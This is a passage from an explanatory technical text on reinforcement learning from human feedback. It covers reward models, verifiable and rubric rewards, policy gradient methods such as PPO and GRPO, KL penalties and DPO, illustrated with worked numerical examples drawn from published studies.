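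The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A positive score then means that a summary scored above the average reference.

### Ranking several outputs at once

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the same loss for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following forerunner of ChatGPT. To collect comparisons faster, they asked labellers to rank between 4 and 9 outputs for each prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9. Ranking nine outputs therefore gives as many pairs as reading 72 outputs two at a time.

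The 36 pairs contain less information than 36 independent comparisons would. Nine outputs can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, whereas 36 independent yes/no judgments could carry 36. Each output also appears in eight pairs, so when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the same output could appear in up to eight separate weight updates during a single pass. Their reward models already tended to overfit (begin memorising the training examples) after one pass, and with the shuffled pairs they overfit within the first pass.

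The fix was to put all the pairs from one prompt into a single update. The reward model scores each of the K outputs once, and the loss is the average over all the pairs. This stopped the overfitting and considerably improved accuracy on held-out data. It also saved computation, because nine outputs need nine scorings instead of two for each of 36 pairs. Averaging also means that a prompt with nine outputs counts no more than a prompt with four.

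The risk of training a reward model on the same data for a second pass depends on the setup. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models using several datasets and base models, and eight of their 18 best models had trained on their data twice.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns only the preferences of the labellers it was trained on. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted preferences with 72.4% accuracy for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those left out. Training labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which left little room for improvement. They used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training larger reward models could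 be unstable.

### What a larger reward model learns

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. Over the ranges tested, these gains add up to about 3.3 points from data and 11 from model size. At these rates, doubling the model adds as much accuracy as roughly tripling the comparisons. Disagreement among labellers limits how far accuracy can rise, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

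The researchers also tested what the reward models had learned, using specially constructed pairs of summaries. In one test, labellers improved a summary with the smallest edit they could. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 82.8%, close to the 84.1% of the time that other people preferred it. Another test swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, for example by changing "my boyfriend lied to me" to "I lied to my boyfriend", which keeps nearly all the same words. The smaller model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time and the larger one 97.2%. This suggests that the models had learned more than which words tend to appear in good summaries.

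The larger model was biased toward longer summaries. When an edit both improved and shortened a summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy in training can exploit such a bias by writing longer summaries.

### Why accuracy is not enough

A policy can learn slowly from an accurate reward model if the scores are too close together. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give three answers, and C is better than B, which is better than A. A reward model that scores A, B and C at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks every pair correctly. But reinforcement learning favours outputs that score above the policy's average, and C is only 0.01 above it. Another reward model that scores them at 0, 1 and 0.9 ranks B and C in the wrong order, but it quickly moves the policy away from A.

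*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this difference by reward variance, the variance of the rewards that a policy's own outputs receive for a given prompt. In the example, it is about 0.00007 for the accurate model and 0.2 for the inaccurate one. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The result applies to the true reward as well as to the one used in training. Reward models need to be on a common scale when their variances are compared, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100.

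To test the theory, the researchers treated a strong existing reward model as the true reward and used it to label comparisons. They trained five reward models, varying the share of training prompts whose comparisons used the policy's own outputs rather than outputs from a public dataset. They also made a "compressed" version of the true reward, which kept its ranking of outputs but narrowed the gaps between their rewards. The table shows three of the five trained models alongside the compressed and true rewards.

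| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on dataset outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on policy outputs only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half policy, half dataset | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on dataset outputs only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

A policy with 2.8 billion parameters learned much more slowly from the compressed reward than from less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the trained reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, but that is weak evidence about ordinary reward models,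 because the set was small and the researchers had built one of its models to be both accurate and slow to learn from.

The reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and can then fall. In a separate test of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the policy, since policies generate different outputs and a reward model may separate one policy's outputs well and another's poorly.

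*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that some reward errors speed up training. In the simplest case it analyses, the push on an output is its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and everything else scores −1. The push toward the mediocre answer is then about 90 times as strong, so the policy concentrates on it and can stay there for a very long time. A reward function that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would prevent this.

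### Testing a reward model before using it

Developers want to choose a reward model without doing a full training run for each candidate. RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, precise instructions, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In the first five areas, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In the sixth, which includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", it should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green.

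The best model at publication averaged 84.1%, scoring 98% on staying on topic but only 66% on following precise instructions. *R-Align* (2026) has since reported 87.9% for Qwen3-14B, a general language model used as a judge.

These scores predict how well a reward model works for best-of-n sampling better than they predict how well it works for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on standard tests, and benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87. This makes sense because best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks outputs. They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Those scoring from 50% to 68% on the benchmark produced similarly good policies when the reward model and the policy had the same lineage and similar training prompts. High-scoring reward models from another lineage often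 failed to improve the policy, even when the reward model and the policy descended from the same pretrained model. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model.

Later results also suggest that benchmark scores are a weak guide to how well a reward model works in training. *R-Align* compares two judge models with similar benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily under both during training, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors on outputs that score below the policy's average, since such errors do little harm. This usually strengthened the measure's correlation with the true improvement, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. *Personalized RewardBench*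 (2026), which tests how well reward models reflect individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks. A benchmark can rule out poor reward models, but a short training run with the intended policy is a better guide to which of the remaining ones will work.

### Verifiable rewards

With a verifiable reward, a program scores the model's output. It might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a test suite on generated code, and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The RLHF Book traces the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to Tülu 3 in 2024. The designer needs problems with known answers or good tests, and code to extract the answer from the model's text. The method suits mathematics, programming and precise instructions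 such as "start with a verb". *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds tasks for models that handle images, such as reading printed text and counting objects.

A program scores the same output the same way every time, but it checks only what its designer thought to check. Shang and colleagues point out that mathematics checkers usually ignore intermediate steps and sometimes misparse a correct answer, and that no test suite covers every case. A verifiable reward can therefore be an imperfect proxy too.

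The problems must also match the policy's ability. If the policy passes with probability R, the reward variance is R(1 − R). This is 0.25 when the policy passes half the time, about 0.01 when it passes 1% of the time, and zero when it always passes or always fails, as Verma's search agent did before SFT.

Partial credit can help when full success is rare, but it can also keep the policy from learning the whole task. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on prompts with two formatting requirements each. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier at the start, the policy could learn only that one with partial credit, while it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. In some cases only partial credit worked,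 so the designer has to try both.

### Rubrics scored by a model

Medical advice has no single correct answer for a program to match, but an expert can list what a good answer should contain. A rubric is such a list, and a language model acts as judge by checking an output against each item. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as the weighted share of items that the output satisfies:

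r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the output meets item j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the item's weight. A verifiable reward is the special case with one item and a program as the judge.

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential rubric items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. With one item of each kind, an answer that misses only the optional item scores 2.6 / 2.9, or 0.90. An answer that misses only the essential item still scores 0.66, which may be too high if that item is "tell the patient to call an ambulance". They call fixed weights brittle, and got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10.

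Each prompt needs its own rubric, because generic items such as "the response is concise" worked less well. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 items per prompt from a reference answer. In one experiment they trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
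|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates the answer without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer also produced most of the gain over an unaided judge, so part of the rubric's value lies in the expert knowledge behind it. The test favours rubric training because HealthBench scores answers with rubrics and because the same judge model scored answers in training and testing. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is a fairer check. Policies trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher on it, in relative terms, than those trained on a judge's unaided ratings, compared with 31% higher on HealthBench.

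Rubrics suit open-ended tasks where experts can describe a good answer, and developers can combine them with verifiable rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining the two did better than either alone. It also describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the answer is correct.

### Rewards for parts of an output

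All the rewards so far give one number for a whole output, which does not show where a long answer went wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) give rewards during the answer instead. To reduce toxic language, they ran a toxicity classifier on the text so far after each sentence and used the drop in its score as that sentence's reward. These rewards add up to the score before the first sentence minus the score for the full text. Apart from a constant, this is the same total as a single reward at the end, but it is divided among the sentences.

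One approach to scoring long answers to factual questions uses three reward models trained on errors that people marked in the text. The first checks each clause-sized piece for irrelevance or repetition (weight 0.3), the second checks each sentence for false or unsupported claims (weight 0.5), and the third scores the whole answer for completeness (weight 0.3). Each check gives +1 for a pass and −1 for an error, so a sentence whose last clause passes the first check but which contains a false claim gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 at its last token.

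Narrow questions may also be easier to learn. The completeness model predicted 70.9% of comparisons correctly, while a model trained on overall preferences predicted 57.2%. The two figures come from different sets of labels, so they mainly show that people's overall preferences were harder to predict.

The designer has to choose which types of error to score, how much text each score covers, and how to weight the scores, and these choices interact. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the answers became about three-quarters longer and copied heavily from the source passages. Without the factual model, the answers became shorter and contained more invented claims. The extra scoring added only about 1% to training time on this task, but the toxicity task needed a classifier call for every sentence. The approach suits long answers in which people can locate the errors.

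The equivalent for step-by-step reasoning is a process reward model, which scores each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. It is useful when a correct final answer might rest on a faulty argument. The designer has to divide the reasoning into steps and get a label for each. People can supply the labels, or a program can have the policy finish the solution several times from each step and record how often it reaches the right answer.

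## How reward changes the weights

SFT follows the gradient of its loss, which changes smoothly with the weights, but the reward for a sampled answer changes in jumps. Suppose a policy gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, and a small change to one weight raises this to 0.801. The policy will almost always sample the same word and earn the same reward. Occasionally it will sample a different word, and the reward will jump. Neither outcome shows which way to move the weight. Many reward functions, such as test suites, also have no gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) gives these two obstacles as the reason for using policy gradient methods.

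### The policy gradient

The average reward does change smoothly. Leaving the KL penalty aside for now, the average for one prompt is J = Σ π(y) r(y). Each output's reward is a fixed number, so only the probabilities depend on the weights. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights:

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

This sum covers far too many outputs to compute. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇ ln π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), so π(y) ∇ ln π(y) can take the place of ∇π(y):

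∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ ln π(y) = E[r(y) ∇ ln π(y)]

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, so the training program can estimate it from a batch of rollouts without differentiating the reward. For each rollout, the program finds the change in the weights that would make that output more likely and applies it in proportion to the reward. Standard software can differentiate ln π(y) exactly because it is a sum over tokens.

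The policy gradient can be checked against the slope of the average reward using a policy with a single weight θ. Suppose the policy answers correctly with probability p = σ(θ), and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 when p is 0.2. In the policy gradient, each correct answer contributes ∇ ln p = 1 − p = 0.8, and wrong answers add nothing because their reward is 0. Since 20% of samples are correct, the average is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which matches the slope.

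The SFT gradient looks very similar, but it averages ∇ ln π(y) over human-written examples and has no reward factor.

With a yes/no reward, the policy gradient is the SFT gradient on the policy's own passing outputs, multiplied by the pass rate. Each update changes the policy, so the next one needs fresh samples. Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning can lower an output's probability directly, by giving it a negative weight. But it cannot reinforce an answer that the policy never samples, whereas SFT can raise the probability of any answer a person writes. Reinforcement learning also gives every token in a rollout the same weight, so a clumsy sentence in a good answer becomes more likely along with the rest.

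### Variance and baselines

Adding 10 to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it makes the gradient much harder to estimate. The table continues the example with p = 0.2 and shows the gradient estimate from a single rollout.

| Weight on correct and wrong answers | Estimate from a correct answer | Estimate from a wrong answer | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
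| 11 and 10 | 8.80 | −2.00 | 0.16 | 4.32 |
| 0.8 and −0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

All three rows give the correct slope on average. In the second row, however, most rollouts point in the wrong direction, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true slope takes about 73,000 rollouts, compared with 225 in the third row. The third row weights each rollout by its reward minus the average reward, which is 0.2 for the rewards in the first row and 10.2 for those in the second.

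The number subtracted is the baseline, and the difference is the advantage. Subtracting a baseline b does not bias the gradient, because the term it removes has an average of zero:

E[b ∇ ln π(y)] = b Σ π(y) ∇ ln π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof allows the baseline b to depend on the prompt but not on the sampled output. REINFORCE leave-one-out meets this condition by sampling several answers to a prompt and using the average reward of the others as each answer's baseline. Including an answer's own reward in the average slightly violates the condition. Lambert shows that, with K answers, this multiplies every advantage by (K − 1)/K, so the update is smaller but has the same direction.

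### One PPO step

OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method, for its summarisation models and InstructGPT. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

In each step, the policy first generates a batch of answers, and the program records the probability of every token. The reward model then scores each complete answer. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually add this score at the last token but apply the KL penalty at every token. The penalty for a token is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is negative, and so acts as a bonus, when the policy gives the token a lower probability than the reference model does.

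Suppose a three-token answer scores 1.0, and β is 0.05, the value that Stiennon and colleagues used.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Probability under the reference model | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reward after the KL penalty | −0.035 | 0.035 | 1.000 |
| Value prediction before the token | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| One-step error δ | 0.265 | −0.065 | 0.400 |
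| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

The predictions in the fourth row come from a value network, a second model that estimates the remaining reward. The one-step error δ is the reward for a token plus the next prediction, minus the current prediction. For token 1, it is −0.035 + 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.265, so the answer looked more promising after that token than before it.

PPO turns these errors into advantages by working backwards from the end, adding λ times the next token's advantage to each error. With λ = 0, the advantage would be just the error δ, so a poor value network would distort the policy's updates. With λ = 1, it would be the reward received from that point on minus the prediction, which depends less on the value network but is noisier. Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95. At that setting, token 2 gets a positive advantage despite its negative error, because the answer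 ended well.

Generating text is slow, so developers want more than one update from each batch. Stiennon and colleagues made four passes over every batch. After the first update, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the ratio w, a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. For each token, it maximises:

min(w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

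Here A is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2, so the clip function limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Token 2 has a positive advantage and began at a probability of 0.2. Once its probability exceeds 0.24, the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. If its advantage were negative, its gradient would vanish below 0.16. If other tokens' updates push a probability the wrong way, taking the minimum preserves the gradient, so the next update can correct it.

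Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Repeated updates without a limit averaged −0.39, mainly because training failed badly on one task, whereas clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Penalising the KL from the previous policy did almost as well, averaging 0.74 at its best setting. These policies had only two hidden layers of 64 units, so the scores are weak evidence about the best ε for a language model. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, because every ratio is then 1. Lambert notes that many language-model runs make only one update per batch, which leaves the KL penalty as the main restraint. Tülu 3 used four PPO passes per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters but only one at 405 billion, to keep training stable.

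The value network learns from the same rollouts, by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Ziegler and colleagues used one network as both policy and value function. Stiennon and colleagues separated the two, because value updates to shared weights partly destroyed the pretrained policy early in training. A value function makes large errors when it starts learning, and correcting them in a shared network also changes the weights that produce text. In their comparison, separate networks earned clearly higher reward. They could also start the value network as a copy of the reward model, which was already trained to score summaries. Using separate networks took more memory, since the policy, reward model and value network were all the same size.

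### Using a group of answers as the baseline

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces PPO's value network with a baseline computed from a group of answers to the same prompt. The value network is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO assigns that advantage to every token in the answer and keeps PPO's clipped ratio.

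If a model gives four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is correct, their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which is 0.5 here and gives 1.5 and −0.5.) One update makes the correct answer more likely and the three wrong ones less likely, without needing a separate network to predict the expected reward.

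If all four answers are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing about the task from such a group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that any remaining gradient comes from the KL term. With 16 answers per prompt, all the rewards in a group are equal 85% of the time if the policy's pass rate is 1%, but almost never if it is 50%. *Rewarding the Unlikely* stores answers with nonzero advantages and updates the policy only when there are enough for a full batch.

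Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried a simpler remedy with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They left equal-score groups out of the loss average so that these groups would not dilute the useful gradients. They also permanently removed any prompt that the policy solved at least 90% of the time. Each change raised the fitted ceiling, their estimate of the pass rate a method would approach with unlimited training.

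Dividing by the standard deviation is a more debatable choice. If one answer in 16 is correct, that answer gets an advantage of 3.9, while each correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1.0. Without the division, the figures would be 0.94 and 0.5. The division therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division to correct this bias, but warns that a rare success on a hard problem may deserve the extra weight. Khatri and colleagues found little difference between dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing.

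GRPO also averages the loss within each answer before averaging over answers, so each token has a weight of 1/4 in a 4-token answer and 1/7 in a 7-token answer. Each token in a long wrong answer is therefore penalized less than each token in a short one. Khatri and colleagues got their highest performance ceiling by averaging the loss over all the tokens in a prompt's answers together.

Value networks can still be useful. Khatri and colleagues describe VAPO, a version of PPO for long reasoning that pretrains its value network and did better than methods without one.

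### Later changes to the ratio

Clipping at 1.2 affects rare and common tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, since its ratio never exceeds 1.11, but a token at 0.01 loses its gradient at 0.012. The rare token may be the start of a better line of reasoning, and holding it back tends to narrow the range of answers. DAPO, a modified GRPO, therefore uses asymmetric clipping, which keeps the lower limit at 0.8 but raises the upper one to 1.28. Khatri and colleagues found that increasing the upper limit raised the fitted ceiling up to a point, then lowered it.

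Two other methods change the ratio itself. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios, because the reward also applies to the whole answer. Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) keeps a ratio for each token but uses it only as a capped weight on the ordinary policy gradient, so a token with a very large ratio still contributes but has limited influence.

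For example, suppose one token in a 1,000-token correct answer has risen from 0.01 to 0.03 since sampling, while all the others are unchanged.

| Method | Ratio | Limit | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3 | 1.2 | No gradient |
| DAPO | 3 | 1.28 | No gradient |
| GSPO | 1.0011 | 1.005 | Still contributes, with the rest of the answer |
| CISPO | 3 | 4 | Contributes with a weight of 3 |

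Khatri and colleagues found that GSPO and CISPO both reached much higher fitted ceilings than DAPO's loss. They chose CISPO partly because it worked equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8, and because some GSPO runs collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier copy rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not a larger one. After they had combined CISPO with their other improvements, they tried switching back to DAPO's loss, and training approached a similar ceiling more slowly.

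Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. Big training systems generate rollouts with one program and compute updates with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities even when the weights are identical, so the ratio differs from 1 before any update. The mismatch is worst at the output layer, which produces the raw score for each token. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding alone can change a token's weight in the distribution by about 6%. When Khatri and colleagues computed the output layer in 32-bit precision in both programs, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Ceilings from repeated runs differed by only about 0.02. In their final recipe, the change made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, perhaps because CISPO is less sensitive to errors in the ratio, but it still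 helped the larger model.

The mismatch also invalidates the proof that baselines are harmless, which requires the average of ∇ ln π(y) to be zero. That is true only if the samples come from π itself. With two programs, each update includes a small push unrelated to which tokens earned the reward. Lambert describes a correction called score centring, which estimates this push and subtracts it, and says that many leading laboratories have quietly adopted it.

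### Keeping or dropping the KL penalty

The KL penalty is partly meant to keep the policy close to text on which the reward model is reliable. That matters much less when a program checks the answers, because a correct number is correct however unusual the text before it. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models switch the penalty off. Khatri and colleagues also left it out, in line with the reports on two large reasoning models, Magistral and MiniMax-M1.

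The penalty can also hinder learning. *CARE-RFT* (2026) points out that it grows without limit as the reference model's probability for a token approaches zero. If the reference model gives a token one chance in a million and the policy gives it one in two, the log ratio is 13.1. At β = 0.05, the penalty for that token is 0.66, or two-thirds of the reward for a correct answer. New reasoning strategies may depend on such tokens. In the paper's experiments, models trained without the penalty improved more on MATH, a set of competition problems. Models trained with it better preserved their factual accuracy and the match between their confidence and their accuracy, a benefit that a developer would miss by measuring only mathematics scores.

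Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found that whether regularisation helps also depends on how difficult the problems are. They sorted mathematics problems by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved them before training. The easy set contained 6,000 problems that the model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, and the hard set contained 5,000 that it solved in at most one attempt in 16. Regularisation gave the highest reward on the easy set, but it destabilised training on the hard set, where removing it raised the reward. They recommend leaving it out for sets that mix easy and hard problems.

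Cheng and colleagues combined the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over more tokens, so the result doesn't isolate the KL penalty's effect. The bonus may have caused much of the harm. They report that on hard problems it could make answer length grow explosively, and that a KL penalty could delay or prevent early instability. Equal-score groups may also explain part of the pattern. At a pass rate of 2%, 72% of 16-answer groups contain no correct answer, and regularisation is the only source of gradient for those groups. But this can't be the whole explanation, because training on the hard set remained unstable even when they excluded those groups from the regularisation terms.

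A KL penalty does not make up for a bad reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for confidence in their own answers, with no outside check. Training eventually collapsed, and a KL penalty only delayed the collapse.

All of these comparisons are affected by how a program applies the penalty. PPO subtracts the log ratio from the reward, which Shah and colleagues show gives the correct gradient on average when the policy trains on its own fresh samples. GRPO adds a KL term to the loss and differentiates it directly. If that term is the plain log ratio, its gradient is ∇ ln π(y), which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline's contribution to the gradient does. The term then adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference model, and in Shah and colleagues' experiments it made training unstable at several values of β. GRPO usually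 avoids this by using u − 1 − ln u, where u is the reference probability divided by the policy's. At each token, the average gradient of this term is that of the reversed KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's choices, so it pulls the policy toward the reference model but does not optimise the intended objective. Training was stable with this version, but subtracting the log ratio from the reward gave better models on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. Cheng and colleagues describe their regularisers as loss terms, so a penalty inside the reward might behave differently on their hard problems.

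## Training on fixed preference pairs or selected samples

PPO and GRPO are online methods, meaning they generate new answers throughout training. Offline methods train on a fixed dataset, as SFT does, using outputs and judgments gathered beforehand. The best-known offline method for learning from comparisons is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Selection methods are simpler. They sample many outputs, keep the ones a judge prefers, and fine-tune on those.

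### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the target distribution, π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). They solve it for the reward by taking logarithms and multiplying by β:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The pairwise loss for reward models, −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The unknown term β ln Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels:

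r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β ln(π*(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x)) − β ln(π*(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x))

Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x)) − β ln(π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x)))

The policy also serves as a reward model. Its implicit reward for an output is β times the log of the ratio of the output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect how outputs for that prompt are ranked.

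For a single pair with β = 0.1, the loss starts at −ln 0.5 = 0.693, because the policy equals the reference model before training and both log ratios are zero. If training raises the preferred output's log-probability by 2 nats and lowers the other's by 1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1. The gap between them is 0.3 and σ(0.3) is 0.574, so the loss falls to about 0.554. The preferred output is now 7.4 times as likely as before, but the implied preference for it is only 57%. Raising that preference to 73% requires a difference of 10 nats between the log ratios, which multiplies the odds of the preferred output over the other by about 22,000.

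The gradient raises ln π(y_w) and lowers ln π(y_l), weighted by β times the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong choice. That weight is 0.05 at the start and 0.043 for the pair above. It is only 0.005 for a pair that the policy ranks correctly by 30 nats, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

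### What DPO removes and what it still needs

DPO requires no reward model, value network or sampling during training. It still needs preference pairs and the reference model's probabilities for them. Ideally, the reference model generated the outputs in the pairs. When the pairs came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred outputs so that it would give such text a reasonable probability. DPO also cannot use a prompt that has no comparison, whereas PPO can use any prompt because the policy generates an answer and the reward model scores it.

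DPO has many variants. If every label for a pair agrees, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' policy-to-reference log-ratios widens. IPO replaces it with a squared loss that is lowest at a gap of 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1. SimPO drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token, while KTO trains on single outputs labelled good or bad.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 20 losses from this family, five times each, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, and no variant was statistically significantly better. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. With five runs per loss, only large differences were detectable. ORPO, which adds an SFT term, reached 53.9%, but its lead over DPO was not significant under the strict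 threshold Li used to account for the many comparisons. The ranking also depended on model size, with SimPO scoring 85.8% and DPO 83.9% at 7 billion parameters.

### Outputs that the pairs do not cover

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. In the worked example, the loss would also be 0.554 if the log-probability of the preferred output had fallen by 7 nats and that of the other output by 10. Because probabilities sum to 1, the probability lost by both outputs must go to other outputs, which may not appear in any comparison.

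*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an example in which DPO allows a policy to favor an output that the reference model never produces. The reference model produces A and B with probability 0.5 each and never produces C. In the only preference pair, A is preferred to B. If the policy gives A probability a and B probability b, the DPO loss is ln(1 + (b/a)^β), which is minimized at b = 0 for any positive a. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.1 and C a probability of 0.9 therefore has the same loss as one that always produces A. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty rules out C, because the penalty is computed over the policy's own outputs and would be infinite if C had any probability.

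The example proves that the loss permits a bad policy but doesn't show that training would produce one. So Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favoring them.

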